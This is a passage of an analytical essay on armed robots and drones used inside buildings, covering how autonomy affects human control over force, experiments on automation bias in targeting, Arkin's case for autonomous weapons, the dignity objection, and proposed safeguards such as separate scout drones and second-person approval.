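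| Robots and drones near Kharkiv, 2025 | Operators | Operators | Operators | Live video | Yes, and they accepted a surrender | Fair: the brigade's video and account |
| V2U, late 2025 | Software | Probably software | Probably software | Nothing, without a modem | No | Fair: captured drones, mostly examined by Ukraine |
| Archer AI, Pentagon contest, 2026 | Pilot, then software | Operator | Operator | Live video | Probably only while the link held | Limited: public ranking, secret scoring |
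| Scout AI demonstration, about 2026 | Software | Software | Software, after a human command | Not reported | Not reported | Weak: one company test |

### Autonomous navigation and control over force

The machines in the table that navigated on their own did not consistently leave people with less control over force. Nova 2 and the CERBERUS robots did most of their own navigating but carried no weapons. Operators steered the explosive M113s in Gaza the whole way and chose when to detonate them, but they may have known less about who was in the building than any other operators in the table.

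Among the nine armed machines, roughly, the more a machine steers itself, the less control people have over its use of force. People steered SWORDS, the Dallas robot, the M113s and the Kharkiv machines, and made every decision about force. Guided FPV drones steer themselves at the end, when the pilot may no longer be able to stop them. The V2U and Scout AI's drones steered themselves throughout, and their software probably made the final decision too. In Scout AI's test, Jacobs writes, the drone received "computational clearance" to detonate. Lanius is an exception if Elbit's description is accurate, because it can search a house alone but needs a person's approval to attack. Nine well-known cases are too few to establish a trend, especially when the evidence for some is thin.

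The radio link probably explains much of the pattern. Engineers make drones steer themselves because walls or jamming may cut the link to the pilot, who then can't approve or cancel anything. Autonomous navigation makes an unsupervised attack possible, but designers can instead have the drone land or come back when it loses the link.

People can also keep formal control but make their decision before the weapon has found anyone. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes systems in which operators define a set of targets and a "kill box", the area where the weapon may attack.

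### Approving an attack inside a house

Approving an attack gives an operator real control only if they have enough information, enough time, a working link and the freedom to refuse. All four are hard to achieve with a small armed drone inside a house.

More video does not always provide enough information to identify a threat. On 29 August 2021, US forces attacked a white Toyota in Kabul because they believed it carried a bomb for Islamic State. They killed ten civilians, seven of them children. According to *Out of three or four in a room*, a military investigation suggested that analysts had misinterpreted the intelligence, which included eight hours of drone video. A drone with seven minutes of battery would provide far less footage. Extra video helps only if it shows something that distinguishes a threat from a harmless person, such as the person's hands in good light or their response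 when someone calls to them.

Two minutes may be enough for the operator to judge one person in one room, but not five people in different rooms. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* raises a similar concern about fighter pilots who supervise armed drones. If the software quickly lists several targets, a pilot may overlook a civilian aircraft among them. The operator of an indoor drone is not also flying an aircraft, but his unit may be under fire.

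If a drone loses its radio link, an operator's approval may be out of date by the time the drone can act on it. Suppose a drone finds a man with a long object in a room 40 seconds' flight beyond radio range. It flies back into range to show the picture, the operator takes 30 seconds to approve an attack, and the drone returns to the room. By then the picture is 110 seconds old. The man may have put the object down or left, and somebody else may be standing there. The drone has also used more than a quarter of a seven-minute battery. A radio relay in the hallway would solve much of this problem, unless someone knocked it over or jammed it.

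The law gives operators considerable freedom to refuse. It permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to attack every one, as Shereshevsky (2026) notes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Military hierarchy makes that freedom harder to use. A brain-imaging study, *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, found that officer cadets felt less in control of their actions than civilians did when they disobeyed orders, even when disobeying helped someone. The study took place in a laboratory and used indirect measures, but soldiers' accounts from Gaza also suggest that hierarchy makes refusal harder. In one case, a sergeant's unit objected to sending Palestinians into buildings but complied after a senior officer dismissed its concerns.

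Commanders can also discourage refusal without ordering anyone to approve. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, argues that armed forces that reward speed narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there is a choice. Another warns that human review becomes a formality as the time between detection and attack shrinks. The Pentagon's close-quarters contest rewarded speed and had no published penalty for hitting a civilian. An operator trained under such rules would have good reason to think that refusing an attack counted as a failure.

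### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Both have contributed to disasters. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units routinely relied on the automatic settings. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and two colleagues, whose experiment on cadets is described below, the ship's system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

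Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst, how well tested the adviser was said to be, and whether the advice was correct.

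Participants changed 23 percent of the answers on which they received advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. People who got every practice picture right changed 18 percent of their answers after advice from an algorithm, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. The study suggests that a little familiarity with AI can make people rely on it more. But changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these rates are an indirect measure of automation bias.

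In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) examined responses to good and bad advice separately. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group did so in 9 percent.

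Those percentages are easy to misread because they appear to be based on all the easier rounds with advice from the algorithm, including rounds where the advice was right. A separate analysis limited to wrong advice estimated the rates at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The study also reports algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of trials in each group. That figure is probably much too high, because it seems to include trials where people kept an answer that was already correct. The cadets' advantage is more convincing, but it doesn't prove that military training caused it, because the cadets also knew more about AI, did better on the practice task and took the test three years after the public did.

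The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the claim is true, but soldiers with an indoor attack drone have no published error rates to check it against.

Wrong advice had a much larger effect in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants played a simulated drone mission with 12 trials. In each trial, they saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave random advice, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3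 percent of the time in an experiment with 135 participants and 67.3 percent in another with 423. In the smaller experiment, accuracy fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent when the robot disagreed.

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference, and even a plain machine that gave advice in a text box changed people's answers 65.1 percent of the time. People were more reluctant to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, which suggests they took the simulated killing seriously.

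Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied soldiers using a much more realistic system, a replica of a real targeting aid. Their *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to Shereshevsky, participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The soldiers' caution about the AI is useful if the system is wrong, but the effect of the extra information is harder to judge, because making soldiers more willing to approve a strike is an improvement only if the strike is justified.

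The experiments probably disagree partly because some participants could check the advice better than others. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while participants in the simulated drone mission had to rely on their memory of a picture shown for less than a second. Their average confidence in their first answers was about 55 out of 100. An operator looking at a dim figure in a bedroom may be closer to their situation than to the cadets', though he can move the drone and look again if he has time.

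### What the experiments cannot show about combat

None of these experiments tested soldiers under fire, and most of the participants were civilians or students. A frightened or tired operator could rely more on the software, or he could distrust it after seeing it fail. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military target identification. Soldiers in a study may also be more careful because they know researchers are watching.

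A reader of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) raised that objection to the Israeli study. The reader quoted a passage from the study about reports that operators using Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested people to target in Gaza, had approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If they are right, an experiment on individual operators would miss the most important decision, which a commander had already made for all of them.

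The advice in the aircraft and robot experiments was also wrong about half the time. A well-tested detector would be wrong less often, but that could make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate. After hundreds of correct alerts, an operator may no longer check closely enough to catch the first serious mistake.

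The aircraft experiments measured only what people did after receiving advice, so they reveal little about the danger when software gives none. If the software fails to flag a child behind a sofa, the operator may assume that nobody is there. Many experiments also leave out the option to wait. *Robots in the moral loop*, which concerns machine advice in military ethics, criticises earlier research for relying on dilemmas with only two options. In a house, the best decision may often be to keep watching or to send another drone.

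### Arkin's case for autonomous weapons

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose work the US Army partly funded, thinks machines could eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do. Arkin defines lethal autonomy as the ability to attack without a person starting or confirming the attack. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A machine has no life to protect, so it does not need to shoot in self-defence.
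2. If it is unsure who someone is, it can hold its fire, wait and look again.
3. It can carry better sensors than human eyes, and it feels neither fear nor anger.
4. It will therefore make fewer mistaken attacks than a soldier would.
5. If machines replace soldiers in such situations, fewer civilians will die, even though the machines will still make mistakes.

An autonomous robot doesn't need to shoot to save itself, but neither does an operator outside the building. The Ukrainians who took prisoners through a drone's camera could read the cardboard sign because the men in the dugout couldn't hurt them. This is a strong argument for removing the soldier from the doorway, but removing the operator as well requires a further argument. The fact that a robot can be lost without a death also doesn't reduce the danger a suspect poses to other people. In Dallas, the officers feared that Micah Johnson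 would escape and kill again.

Arkin's point about emotions fits that further argument better, because an operator can be angry even when he is safe. According to another reader's summary on Schneier on Security, Israeli participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. A machine would not be vengeful, but its designers and commanders can be, and they decide whom it may attack and how certain it must be.

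Small armed drones are also poorly suited to waiting, because they can fly for only a few minutes and may have a poor view if they land. A tracked robot could watch a hallway all night, so Arkin's argument applies better to a heavy ground robot than to the small flying munitions that armies are buying for indoor use.

Waiting also helps only if the machine can recognise what it sees. False alerts can outnumber correct ones, as in the invented search of 100 houses, and a second look may not remove them. Human analysts had hours to look at the car in Kabul and still misunderstood it. Arkin's argument depends on machines making fewer mistakes than soldiers in the same rooms, and no public test has compared the two.

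Even a more careful machine could lead to more deaths if it made raids easier to carry out and therefore more frequent. If soldiers killed an average of one civilian in every ten raids and machines killed one in every 20, an army that went from 100 raids a year with soldiers to 300 with machines would kill 15 civilians instead of 10. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany make a related argument about AI systems that suggest targets. A traditional process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. An army that could previously attack only some of its lawful targets might then attack nearly all of them.

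Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical, and the evidence from the cases is mixed. Israeli officers said the use of explosive M113s had tripled before the offensive on Gaza City, and the vehicles spared the army many dangerous searches. But US police departments largely did not copy Dallas, though many already owned suitable robots. Lower risk to soldiers makes more raids possible, but whether they happen still depends on orders and politics.

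Mike LeBlanc, whose company makes humanoid robots, uses a lower standard than Arkin. He told CBN that a landmine kills anyone who touches it, and that a weapon with AI would make better decisions than a pit with spikes. That is probably true, but landmines and spiked pits are among the least discriminating weapons available. In a house, the realistic alternative is a soldier or a remotely operated drone, and showing that an AI weapon is better than either would take much stronger evidence.

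### The objection from dignity

Some critics would reject autonomous killing even if it saved civilians. They argue that taking a life requires someone to recognise the victim as a person and to take responsibility for the decision. They say a machine that classifies a man cannot understand what his death means. On this view, letting software select an enemy fighter as a target wrongs him, even if attacking him would otherwise be lawful.

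The usual reply is that war already kills people without considering them individually. A gunner seldom knows whom his shell will hit, and a landmine explodes no matter who sets it off. If an autonomous drone killed fewer residents than soldiers would, the residents it would have saved could also complain that refusing to use it showed them too little respect. Critics can answer that the gunner at least decides to fire, but this is a weak answer when he has no idea whom the shell will hit.

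In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow examines the debate between Arkin and his critics and concludes that the theory behind calling such weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban. These cases make it difficult to rely on dignity alone, because respect requires at least some attention to the person who may die, and a human decision does not guarantee that. People controlled the explosive M113s throughout, but if no one had checked the building, nobody considered an unseen resident as an individual. The dignity objection is strongest when a person could have looked and the army chose to leave the judgement to software.

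### Safeguards for armed indoor drones

No published trial seems to have compared safeguards for armed drones inside houses, so the arguments for these safeguards rely mostly on reasoning and on evidence from other machines.

**The scout and the weapon should be separate machines.** An unarmed scout gives soldiers time to check who a man is before they attack him. It also gives a gunman time to move or shoot someone, so soldiers will sometimes die because of the delay. Separation protects people much less if a network sends the scout's label for a person straight to an armed drone. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that recommends targets, and that the software's recommendations are hard to verify independently. A person therefore needs to judge the target before the armed drone attacks, using more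 than the scout's label.

Attacks should require a second person's approval. If two people each wrongly approve 10 percent of the unlawful attacks they see, and their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent will pass both. If the second person usually follows the first and stops only one in five of those mistakes, 8 percent will pass. The second person should therefore give a verdict before seeing either the software's label or the first person's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they receive advice, which reduced overreliance on AI in an experiment on planning healthy meals. Answering first is probably not enough, because participants in Holbrook's experiments did so and still changed their answers most of the time when the robot disagreed. A second check also takes time, so it is more practical for a planned attack than for stopping a gunman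 who is firing.

A drone could disarm its charge and land or return if it loses contact with its operator. This would protect a child who walks in after the operator loses the picture, and would prevent the kind of attack that the V2U probably makes. It also gives the enemy a reason to jam the link. At six metres per second, a drone that waits half a second before disarming travels three metres, enough to cross a small room. A shorter delay would cause more false aborts because radio signals cut out briefly indoors. An army should probably accept those in a house where civilians may be present, but it could reasonably choose a longer delay for a bunker it has watched for days.

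The army should store the drone's video, its software's labels and the operator's response somewhere other than on the drone. The recording on the dead dog in Shejaiya was of little help because nobody could retrieve it in time. Records can show whether operators had time to think and whether they ever refused, though they cannot prevent the first wrongful attack. They could also address a concern, described by the Australian Army Research Centre, that soldiers may take less care if they can blame the technology afterwards.

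An operator who approves every attack may have received only good recommendations, so a low refusal rate alone doesn't show that operators are failing to check them. In training, an army could include alerts about harmless people and compare the operators' answers with who was in the room. If the operators approve many attacks on harmless people, requiring their approval provides little protection.
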